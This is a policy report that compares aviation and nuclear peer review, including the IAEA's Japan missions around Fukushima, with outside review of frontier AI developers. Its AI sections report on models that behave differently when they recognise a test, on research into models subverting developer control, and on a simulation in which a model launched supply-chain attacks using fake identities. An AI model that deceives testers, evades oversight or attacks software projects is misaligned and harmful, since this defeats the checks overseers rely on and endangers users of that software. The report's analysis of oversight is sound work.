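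The FAA goes further and gives countries both the questions and the answers. Barbagallo argued that this did not matter because the countries had to prove they had applied the standards "for a long period of time". A long run of inspection records is harder to stage than an interview. ICAO could make rehearsal less useful by choosing the airport or airline on the morning of the visit and asking to follow an ordinary inspection there.

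Thailand concluded that authorities should always be ready for an audit instead of preparing just beforehand. But after Thailand scored highly, CAAT's director general expected a "considerable interval" before the next audit. If CAAT's work begins to slip, foreign inspectors who check Thai aircraft abroad may therefore notice before ICAO does.

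## How a host can accept a review and leave its findings undone

In June 2007, foreign experts reviewing Japan's nuclear regulator recommended that its inspectors be allowed to inspect at any time. Japan had not made that change when three reactors melted down at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. Inspectors had this authority by January 2020, after Japan had set up a new regulator and hosted a second review. A host can cooperate fully with reviewers and still do little about their findings, because it asks for the scope it wants, announces the result at home and decides whether to invite the reviewers back. Unlike Thailand after its 2015 aviation audit, Japan did not risk losing access to a market by waiting.

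### Six days in June 2007

The IRRS mission lasted from 25 to 30 June, a shorter period than any full mission under the IAEA's current guidelines. According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), two IAEA officials and ten experts from nine countries reviewed the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). They read its self-assessment, interviewed its staff and watched its inspectors work at a nuclear plant.

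Japan asked the team to leave out radiation protection and to cover only nuclear power plants, which excluded the fuel factories that NISA also regulated. Japan's worst nuclear accident before the review killed two workers at a fuel factory in Tokaimura in 1999, as the IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety* recounts. The team did not review emergency preparedness either. Investigators of the Fukushima accident later blamed poor crisis management, among other failings.

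The team praised Japan's "comprehensive national legal and governmental framework" and the country's habit of improving it after incidents. The team also made several findings that look important in hindsight.

| What the team saw | What it asked for | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| NISA shared duties with the Nuclear Safety Commission, which advised the government and double-checked NISA's licensing work | Clarify the two bodies' roles, especially in writing safety guides | Recommendation |
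| The law confined inspections to set times, and wider access sometimes depended on a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator | Make sure inspectors can inspect at any time | Recommendation |
| Events at foreign plants had usually not led to countermeasures in Japan | Use inspection and enforcement to make operators learn from other plants | Recommendation |
| No legal rules covered accidents worse than those a plant was designed to withstand, so operators' precautions were voluntary | Continue developing a systematic approach to such accidents | Suggestion |
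| NISA was attached to the energy agency | Reflect NISA's independence more clearly in law | Suggestion |

The executive summary listed five high-priority matters. These included the roles of NISA and the commission but none of the other four findings in the table. A minister who read only the summary would not have learned that inspectors lacked free access to the plants.

### How the team described NISA's independence

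NISA was attached to the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy (ANRE), which was part of the economy ministry, METI. Both ANRE and METI promoted nuclear power. METI's minister signed reactor licences, and many of NISA's policy staff were career METI officials who would move on to other parts of the ministry.

The team nevertheless wrote that "NISA is effectively independent from ANRE, in correspondence with the GS-R-1", the IAEA's standard for legal and governmental arrangements. It suggested only that this situation "could be reflected in the legislation more clearly in future". This finding leaves open whether NISA was independent of METI, whose minister had the final say on licences.

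The reviewers had some grounds for judging that Japan met the standard, since the law required the minister to put safety first if it conflicted with promoting nuclear power. But this protection depended on the same minister who was responsible for energy policy. Having made that judgment, the team had little basis for recommending a separate regulator, and a government that wanted to keep NISA where it was could cite the review in its support.

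The team may also have misread NISA's relations with the industry. It thought NISA "seems to direct and overrule operating organizations", and it encouraged the two sides to build trust. After the accident, government, parliamentary and private investigations blamed collusion between regulators and the industry, according to Claims Journal (2016). Both descriptions could be accurate, because a regulator can be overbearing about equipment details and still give way on expensive questions. But a team that spends six days with officials and company representatives is unlikely to uncover collusion between them.

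### Nearly four years without action

Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted the 2016 review team, said that the 2007 mission had raised the inspection problem but Japan never acted on it. NISA was already starting to let inspectors make observations outside the official inspection periods, which it called "inspector investigations". This partial substitute may have made a change in the law seem less urgent.

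The findings on organisation do not seem to have led to much change either. The IAEA traces the arrangements at the time of the accident to the government reorganisation of 2001 and the reforms after Tokaimura. In March 2011, NISA was still part of ANRE and the Nuclear Safety Commission was still double-checking its work. NISA may have acted on less visible findings, such as those on training and its own management system, which it was already developing when the team arrived.

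No follow-up mission appears to have taken place before the accident. The next IRRS team came in January 2016 and reviewed a different regulator. The IAEA (2020) called the 2016 mission "initial" and measured Japan's progress against it. Reviewers never formally closed the 2007 findings or judged them neglected.

At the usual interval of two to four years, a follow-up to the 2007 mission would have been due between June 2009 and June 2011, so Japan was not clearly late in inviting one. A team visiting at the start of that period could have told the government in writing that its inspectors still lacked free access. The IAEA could not have made Japan change the law, but ministers would have found it harder to treat the 2007 mission as a success.

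Japan's officials also knew the standards well. *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents* (2012), a chapter of the government inquiry's final report, explains that states may choose whether to adopt the IAEA's safety standards in their own rules. Japan used them as a reference. NISA coordinated Japan's contribution to the standards, and its officials sat on several IAEA committees that reviewed drafts. It is therefore hard to attribute Japan's inaction on inspections to ignorance of what the IAEA expected.

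### What the findings could not have guaranteed

Nobody can say that carrying out the 2007 findings would have prevented the accident. The team reviewed Japan's regulator, not the defences of a particular plant. None of its recommendations on legislation, staffing, operating experience, inspection or regulations mentions tsunamis. Inspectors with free access could have found more breaches of the existing rules, but this alone would not have changed the height of the wave Fukushima Daiichi was designed to withstand.

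Experts also disagreed about the danger. In 2002, a government earthquake research body warned that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. In a 2006 report, the Central Disaster Management Council left such earthquakes out of its disaster planning because some areas along the trench had no record of one. The seismologists interviewed for the inquiry had not expected a magnitude 9 earthquake there.

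The plant's owner, TEPCO, had estimated the chance of a tsunami higher than the plant's design allowed for at around one in 10,000 a year. Over a 40-year operating life, that is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁴⁰ = 0.004, or about 0.4 per cent

TEPCO concluded that the risk from tsunamis was not high. A regulator that accepted this estimate would have had little reason to demand a higher sea wall, even if its inspectors could enter the plant freely.

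The 2007 suggestion about accidents beyond a plant's design is the most relevant to the 2011 Fukushima accident. If Japan had quickly turned voluntary precautions into strict legal requirements, operators might have been better prepared to limit the damage. But the team asked NISA only to "continue to develop" its approach, and set no deadline. To be ready in time, Japan would have had to write the rules, and the plants would have had to install equipment and train crews, in less than four years.

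### A new regulator with the old inspection rules

Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in 2012 and adopted stricter safety requirements for plant operators, but it left the law on inspections mostly unchanged.

A 17-member IRRS team spent 12 days in Japan in January 2016. It found that the NRA had shown independence and transparency, but the inspection rules were still too complex and rigid. Philippe Jamet, the French regulator who led the team, said that "inspectors should be allowed to go where they want" at any time. He had also made the closing remarks at the 2007 mission, as head of the IAEA's division for nuclear installations.

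The 2016 team made 13 recommendations and 13 suggestions. It urged the government to amend the nuclear safety law and urged the NRA to improve its inspectors' skills. Shunichi Tanaka, the NRA's chairman, accepted both criticisms.

The follow-up mission ran from 14 to 21 January 2020, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Report to Japan* (2020). It covered fuel facilities, research reactors, transport and emergency preparedness as well as power plants, so Japan had opened much more of its system to review than in 2007. The team reported that Japanese inspectors now had the right to inspect without notice at any time, twelve and a half years after the first mission asked for free access.

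The right to inspect changed the rules, but it still had to be put into practice. Ramzi Jammal, the Canadian regulator who led the follow-up, listed "the effective implementation of the new inspection regime" among the remaining challenges. The later work of the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) gives some evidence that practice has changed. According to the NRA's yearly account of its work (2026), published in Japanese for the anniversary of the accident, its inspections produced 20 findings between April 2025 and February 2026, all in the lowest category of safety significance. It also sent inspectors back to a reactor at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in May 2025, after the plant's performance indicators triggered extra scrutiny. These figures show that inspectors are active, but not how often they arrive unannounced or what they miss.

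### Disaster or review

Japan created a separate nuclear regulator far more because of the Fukushima disaster than because of peer review. The 2007 review team had called the existing regulator, NISA, "effectively independent" and had not asked for a separate one. Japan abolished NISA only after the meltdowns.

The change in inspections is harder to attribute. Japan did not act on a clear finding from foreign experts between 2007 and 2011. For almost five years after the accident, the inspection law hardly changed, despite the same finding, public anger and a new regulator. Inspectors had their new powers within four years of the second review, so that review probably helped turn a general willingness to reform into a specific change in the law.

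This is only one finding in one country, and other explanations are possible. The NRA had to write new safety requirements and decide which reactors could restart, so it may have planned to deal with inspections next anyway. The 2016 team also addressed its request to both the regulator and the government, which could propose a new law.

Japan had a long history of reforming its nuclear oversight after something went wrong. A radiation incident aboard the nuclear-powered ship *Mutsu* led the government to create the Nuclear Safety Commission in 1978. After the Tokaimura accident, the government raised the commission's staff from 20 to 92 and passed a law on nuclear emergencies. TEPCO's falsification of safety records, discovered in 2002, led to new quality assurance rules and a new inspection body. The main exception was the reorganisation that created NISA in 2001. The government had planned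 it for several years, partly to cut costs.

The 2007 reviewers counted these reforms as a good practice. They also suggested that NISA change its inspections in response to what inspectors found, rather than wait for events. Their review gave Japan a chance to correct a weakness before an accident exposed it. The finding on inspections was therefore a fair test of what a review could achieve without a disaster, and Japan did not act on it.

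Review may have had more influence since then. Japan invited a follow-up to the 2016 mission after four years and another full mission after ten, both within the IAEA's recommended intervals. A regulator created because its predecessor failed has a strong reason to want outside approval, so Japan's recent record is weak evidence of how a country without a serious accident in its past would respond.

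### Findings that the regulator cannot carry out

In 2007 the team told NISA to make sure its inspectors could enter plants at any time, but the law limited their access and NISA could not amend it. The team also suggested a process for changing the type and frequency of inspections without new legislation, but NISA would have needed the legislature's help to create that process.

Staffing raised the same difficulty, because another ministry made the final decision on NISA's staff numbers and the government was cutting administrative posts by 5 per cent over five years. The team recommended that NISA write a plan showing the minimum staff it needed. A clear plan would strengthen NISA's case, but the ministry could still refuse the posts.

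Regulators cannot resolve some findings on their own. In the United Kingdom, only ministers can reform inspectors' pay, and in Nigeria, the regulator's independence depends on the government and the legislature. In such cases, an open finding may reflect a finance ministry's priorities more than the regulator's attitude to safety.

Addressing a recommendation to the right ministry shows who has failed to act, but does not oblige that ministry to do anything. A team could also ask the finance ministry to attend the final meeting and give a date for its decision. The regulator could then cite that commitment when it next asked for money.

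### The 2026 mission and the Hamaoka data

The most recent IRRS mission to Japan took place from 26 January to 6 February 2026, with 18 experts from 17 countries and five IAEA staff. It lasted twice as long as the 2007 visit. Japan received the final report on 6 May, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority had put it online by 13 May, according to its *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026).

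According to the NRA, the team praised the regulator's leadership, transparent decisions and focus on safety. It also commended the meetings at which the NRA and all the nuclear operators review the results of emergency exercises. A month later, in a statement to the IAEA Board of Governors (2026), Japan's ambassador in Vienna, Atsushi Kaifu, said that the agency had "observed a highly independent regulator" and that Japan had begun making further improvements.

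The 2026 team also had criticisms, two of which earlier missions had raised. It said the NRA should strengthen its management system, the procedures by which it plans and checks its own work. The 2007 team had asked NISA to continue developing such a system, and the 2020 team had asked the NRA to fully implement its new one. Staffing has also come up in three missions. The 2026 team called for a multi-year staffing strategy and said the government could help by giving the NRA more freedom to hire and move staff.

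These repeated findings are weaker evidence of neglect than the inspection case, because the NRA is a different organisation from NISA and reviewers can nearly always find something to improve in a management system. But a third finding on the same subject should prompt the next follow-up team to ask what the NRA did about the last one and whether it worked.

The reviewers also wanted the NRA to apply a "graded approach" more consistently, especially in licensing, so that the strictness of regulation matches the size of the risk. The NRA had already identified the problem in its self-assessment and adopted an action plan in October 2025, three months before the team arrived. If it now reforms licensing, the mission will be only partly responsible, although preparing for the mission may have prompted the plan.

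Others can cite such a finding to support their own proposals. JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's forum, describes a set of 12 proposals that cites the mission's finding on the graded approach. The proposals also call for longer intervals between periodic inspections where risk assessments support them. Longer intervals may be sensible, but the NRA's summary of the reviewers' recommendations does not mention them. Readers would need to check the mission report to see whether the foreign experts endorsed this relaxation of the rules.

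A scandal at the Hamaoka plant shows another limit to the praise. Chubu Electric, which had applied to restart two reactors there, deliberately manipulated data used to estimate the strongest earthquake shaking the plant might face. In February 2025, someone reported the misconduct through the official system for safety allegations. The NRA began questioning the company in May, and Chubu acknowledged in December that its own investigation had confirmed misconduct.

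On 14 January 2026, the NRA ordered Chubu Electric to explain itself and stopped reviewing the two applications. The IRRS team arrived 12 days later. In July, the NRA's staff reported that Chubu had continued the fraud after their investigation began, according to Jiji Press's *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026).

The NRA followed up the allegation and halted the applications, which supports the reviewers' good opinion of it. But the allegation came from a tip about ten years after the applications, and the NRA's own screening had not caught the manipulation. The NRA now plans to consider how to improve that screening. IRRS reviewers do not recheck a company's earthquake calculations, so a favourable report cannot show that the regulator would notice false data.

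Japan set up its system for safety allegations after the Tokaimura accident. By 2007 the system had received about 36 reports from plant staff, several of which revealed failings, including falsified data at TEPCO. The IRRS team called the system commendable and urged NISA to keep it. Protecting employees who report fraud is probably more useful for detecting it than inviting another team of foreign regulators.

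### Audits that come late or never happen

Postponing a visit also delays any findings. ICAO granted states ten postponements between 2022 and 2024, about one for every six visits it carried out.

A government may have a good reason to ask to postpone an audit, such as an election, a natural disaster or the replacement of its aviation law. It may also want to delay a bad result. Its old score stands in the meantime, so a state last fully audited ten years ago can look better than a neighbour that was audited last month and received a lower but more accurate score.

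ICAO can respond to repeated delays with a mandatory information request. Such a request helps with urgent dangers but is less useful for checking whether inspectors do their jobs properly, because the government under suspicion supplies the answers.

ICAO has never audited six states. War is an obstacle in some of them, and sending auditors into serious danger just to complete a set of scores would be unreasonable. But a government at war may also have trouble paying inspectors or reaching its own airports. Because the six states have no audit findings, a count of open findings would make them look better than states that auditors have examined thoroughly.

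A country that never invites an IRRS mission has an advantage over one that does, because critics have no mission report to cite against it. Japan's 2007 report at least recorded the inspection problem, so Shima could say publicly in 2016 that the country had known about it for almost nine years.

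## Who reviews frontier AI developers now

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, mostly choose their own outside reviewers and negotiate what those reviewers may see. As of December 2026, independent teams are working inside Anthropic and OpenAI at the companies' invitation, and a British government institute tests models that American developers agree to provide. The main exception is the European Union, whose law gives it power over foreign developers that sell in Europe.

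### Testing a model and reviewing a company

In a model test, outsiders give an AI system tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and record what it does. In a review of a company's practices, they examine how people build and use AI systems, including who watches a model during training, what staff do about warning signs, and whether managers keep the company's safety promises. Of the two, the company review is more like an OSART mission at a nuclear plant.

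External review of frontier AI developers began with model tests, and outside groups have tested early versions of OpenAI's models since GPT-4. Apollo Research (2026) argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that testing only the version about to be released misses too much, because a model can do harm inside the company long before then. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. In addition, a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

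Apollo's example is a recent hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development than the stage at which outsiders usually test a model. Apollo sells its services as a reviewer, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound because no test of a finished model can show how staff handle an alarm during training.

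METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, piloted the wider kind of review in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot, which covered AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) used inside the four companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their "chains of thought", the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

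### The British tests of American models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the clearest example of a government reviewing a foreign developer's work. On 1 December 2026 it published results from testing three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

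AISI had spent five months building the network and expected it to withstand attack for much longer. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore show the models' capabilities, not what a member of the public could get them to do.

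According to Constantin, the institute tested an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched the model later that month and rated it "Critical", its own label for the most dangerous level of cyber capability. AISI published a report supporting the rating about two weeks after the launch. OpenAI may have seen the results privately before the launch, but publicly the institute only confirmed what the company had already announced.

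AISI has also tested how a model behaves when it has a chance to do harm. In September, GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated open-source software projects in 29.2 per cent of runs, using fake identities to submit malicious code, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026).

AISI is part of a British ministry (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), but it is a research body, not a regulator. No British law requires OpenAI to provide a model before release, and AISI cannot stop the release. A company that cooperates also risks headlines about how well its model can hack, which a rival can avoid by not taking part. AISI says it expects to test other companies' frontier models in future. Until it tests them all on the same network, readers cannot tell whether OpenAI's models are more dangerous than the others or were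 only given harder tests.

### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto these conclusions but can require redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company wants outsiders to see the evidence and share reasoned conclusions.

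On 5 November, METR published its first large report from inside Anthropic, which estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. This was about 27 person-weeks of work, somewhat less than a three-week OSART mission with a dozen reviewers. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

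The public can check little of the reasoning. Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing details that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern because those details could help a rival build more dangerous systems sooner. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust. OSART reports give no similar account of the points that the team softened in discussion.

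Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in the same research centre as some of them.

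The most serious complaint, about authority, is correct. A bank supervisor works for a government that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish its findings or withdraw. The complaint about closeness is weaker, because METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic several times, but outsiders can't tell what a more distant reviewer would have added.

Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Faculty, an AI company that began in London, will lead Accenture's work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of review. Yet Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

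### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people there for four months. They are investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether anyone would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is planned.
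- **Transluce**, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the group's terms unusually clearly. OpenAI approves the individual reviewers and can refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI can see the report early and request redactions. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

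The most important restriction is that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will examine at least one. If Apollo is right that some of the worst dangers arise before release, these are the results the public most needs. The board committee will receive them, so a bad finding would not go unseen, but the committee is part of OpenAI.

Under a different restriction, Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken hearsay and resembles OSART reviewers' practice of agreeing facts with plant staff. It also gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can publish evidence that only an embedded reviewer could collect. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*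 (2026) stresses that, in return, Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of reviewers but argues that these agreements fall short of the pledge. Transluce also describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than independent review. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in a second assessment in early 2027.

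### What governments require or propose

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary agreement covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

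A White House task force adopted its charter in October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On 3 December it met the six companies and agreed deadlines for four central goals of what *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) calls a "nonbinding accord". The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and settle minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Board reviews also have a January date, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

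The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards, so they will start without a fixed list like the one ICAO's auditors use. A company can also meet the first deadline with a review whose scope it negotiated. OpenAI already presents its four assessors as fulfilling its pledge under the Accord.

The European Union has gone furthest in law. Its AI Act applies to any developer that offers general-purpose models in Europe, wherever the developer is based, and requires those with the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The code generally calls for independent outside evaluation of the most powerful models, but allows exceptions, for example if a company cannot find a qualified evaluator. OpenAI designed its governance framework partly to satisfy this code and a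 California law.

Under the Act, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Like the FAA, the Commission controls access to a market, which no peer review team does.

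*We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is still a proposal, made on 30 November, and governments have yet to negotiate who would carry out the checks and what they could see.

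Government AI institutes run joint tests through an international network founded in 2024. Its ten founding members include Britain, the European Union, Japan and the United States. The first joint exercise used Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone can download. The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test models consistently across countries and languages, so these exercises were not designed to hold Meta or anyone else to account.

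China was not a founding member. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require certain public services to pass a security assessment. The authorities can ask providers to explain their training data and algorithms, and can suspend a service. But the rules exempt research and internal use that does not reach the public in China, so they do not cover the period before release, which worries Apollo most. Many Chinese developers publish their models for download, which lets foreigners test them without an invitation. The American institute, CAISI, published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. Foreign testers cannot learn from a downloaded model how DeepSeek trains its models or supervises their use, and the American government is not an ideal judge because it has an interest in promoting DeepSeek's American competitors.

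### The terms compared

| Arrangement | Who starts it | What reviewers may see | Who controls the report | Who checks corrections | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI tests | AISI and the developer, by agreement | A model, sometimes before release | AISI publishes it | AISI, if it tests a later model | Publicity; AISI cannot block a release |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Internal tools, data and staff | METR, but Anthropic can require redactions | METR, if it reviews the next risk report | METR can publish its disagreement |
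| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff | The assessors, but OpenAI can request redactions and delays | Later assessments, if OpenAI agrees | Publicity; in Transluce's case, also a full report to a board committee |
| White House Accord | The company, under a voluntary pledge | For company and auditor to agree | For company and auditor to agree | No settled procedure yet | No legal penalty |
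| EU AI Act and code | The developer, or the Commission using its legal powers | Safety documents, and the model if the Commission demands it | The Commission, for its own evaluations | The Commission | Fines, restriction or withdrawal |
| Joint tests by AI institutes | The institutes | A model they choose | The institutes | Nobody, since the aim is better methods | None for the developer |
| China's 2023 rules | Chinese law | Public services, with explanations of data and algorithms | Chinese authorities | Chinese authorities | Orders to correct or suspend a service |

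AISI's tests and European enforcement are fully cross-border, because a public authority examines a foreign developer. The institutes' joint tests also cross borders, but they have little bearing on the developer. Apollo and Faculty, which both began in London, also work with American developers, but they work under contract and do not answer to a foreign government. METR's work at Anthropic and the Accord are American arrangements for American companies.

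Foreign governments can therefore examine models more easily than they can examine companies. Of the reviewers, private groups have the best view of daily practice, but they need the developers' permission. IAEA missions to nuclear plants have the same weakness, since they need an invitation, but the IAEA answers to many states and uses standards those states have agreed on.

The same few reviewers also appear repeatedly. METR works with Anthropic and OpenAI, is a partner of AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office. Sharing a reviewer spreads scarce skills and makes companies easier to compare. But a blind spot in METR's methods could affect several reviews at once, and METR would lose a great deal if the companies stopped cooperating. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the independence of such groups and the state of the science.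 Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has argued that access is of limited use without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

None of the voluntary arrangements includes anything equivalent to the nuclear follow-up mission. METR's reviews of a company's successive reports come closest. Without a list of findings and a date for checking them, nobody can calculate a closure rate, even one as generous as OSART's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

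### When an outside finding changed something

The clearest cases of testers changing a product come from 2025. In September, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. The company also said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to engineering changes. Anthropic reported that government testers had discovered an attack that led it to restructure part of its safeguards.

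These accounts describe specific faults and repairs, and AISI's part in them shows that a foreign institute can get an American company to act. However, the companies wrote the accounts and chose which cases to include. They also had good reason to fix such faults once they knew about them, because a small repair could prevent a damaging public failure. The cases are weaker evidence of how a company would respond if reviewers asked it to delay a profitable model.

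METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are better documented publicly. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as negative. METR then reviewed Anthropic's planned changes and said it expected the public report to reflect them.

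Anyone can compare METR's original and updated reviews, so the influence on the document is fairly clear. In March, METR (2026) had similarly reviewed two successive versions of another Anthropic report. In the terms used for aviation and nuclear power, such revisions are corrective action. They show that Anthropic improved its argument, which is useful, but not that staff train or monitor models any differently.

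METR examined practice more directly by testing Anthropic's internal monitoring. It found weaknesses and gave the company a 26-page report, which METR (2026) expected to help improve the monitoring. That expectation is weak evidence of improvement until someone tests the repaired system.

The most revealing case so far is Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

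In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models in use on 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review gave the public a less reassuring account than the company had, and only a team that had read both versions could have done so. It is harder to establish whether the review also changed what Anthropic did. Later that month the company announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, but Amodei attributed the delay to work on security and alignment and did not say that METR's findings had prompted it.

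## What aviation and nuclear experience implies for reviewing AI developers across borders

Aviation and nuclear power provide good evidence for three rules that should also apply to AI: reviews should not depend on developers volunteering for them, reviewers should look beyond the documents a company supplies, and they should return to check that problems have been fixed. The evidence is weaker on what to publish and which penalties to use, and there is almost none that rival AI developers could review one another. AI also changes much faster than aircraft or reactors, so reviewers would have to return within months rather than years.

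### Proposals for auditing companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent private auditors check developers' safety and security claims. The auditors would see confidential information and examine the whole company, not just a model it is about to release. The proposal draws on financial auditing, product testing and aviation, among other fields. It sorts audits into four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how far outsiders can rely on the result.

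| Level | Length | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Several months | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
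| 3 | Several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they judged that levels 3 and 4 were not yet practical, but thought both might become possible during 2027 with enough investment. They think level 4, which includes unannounced inspections and computer records that reveal tampering, may eventually be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

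An OSART team spends about as long at a nuclear plant as a level 1 auditor would spend on an AI system. But the OSART team watches people work, which gives it some of the direct evidence that level 2 requires. Reviewers' access may therefore matter more than the length of their visit. Two teams could test this by auditing the same company at different levels and comparing their findings. Several of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain influence if auditing grew.

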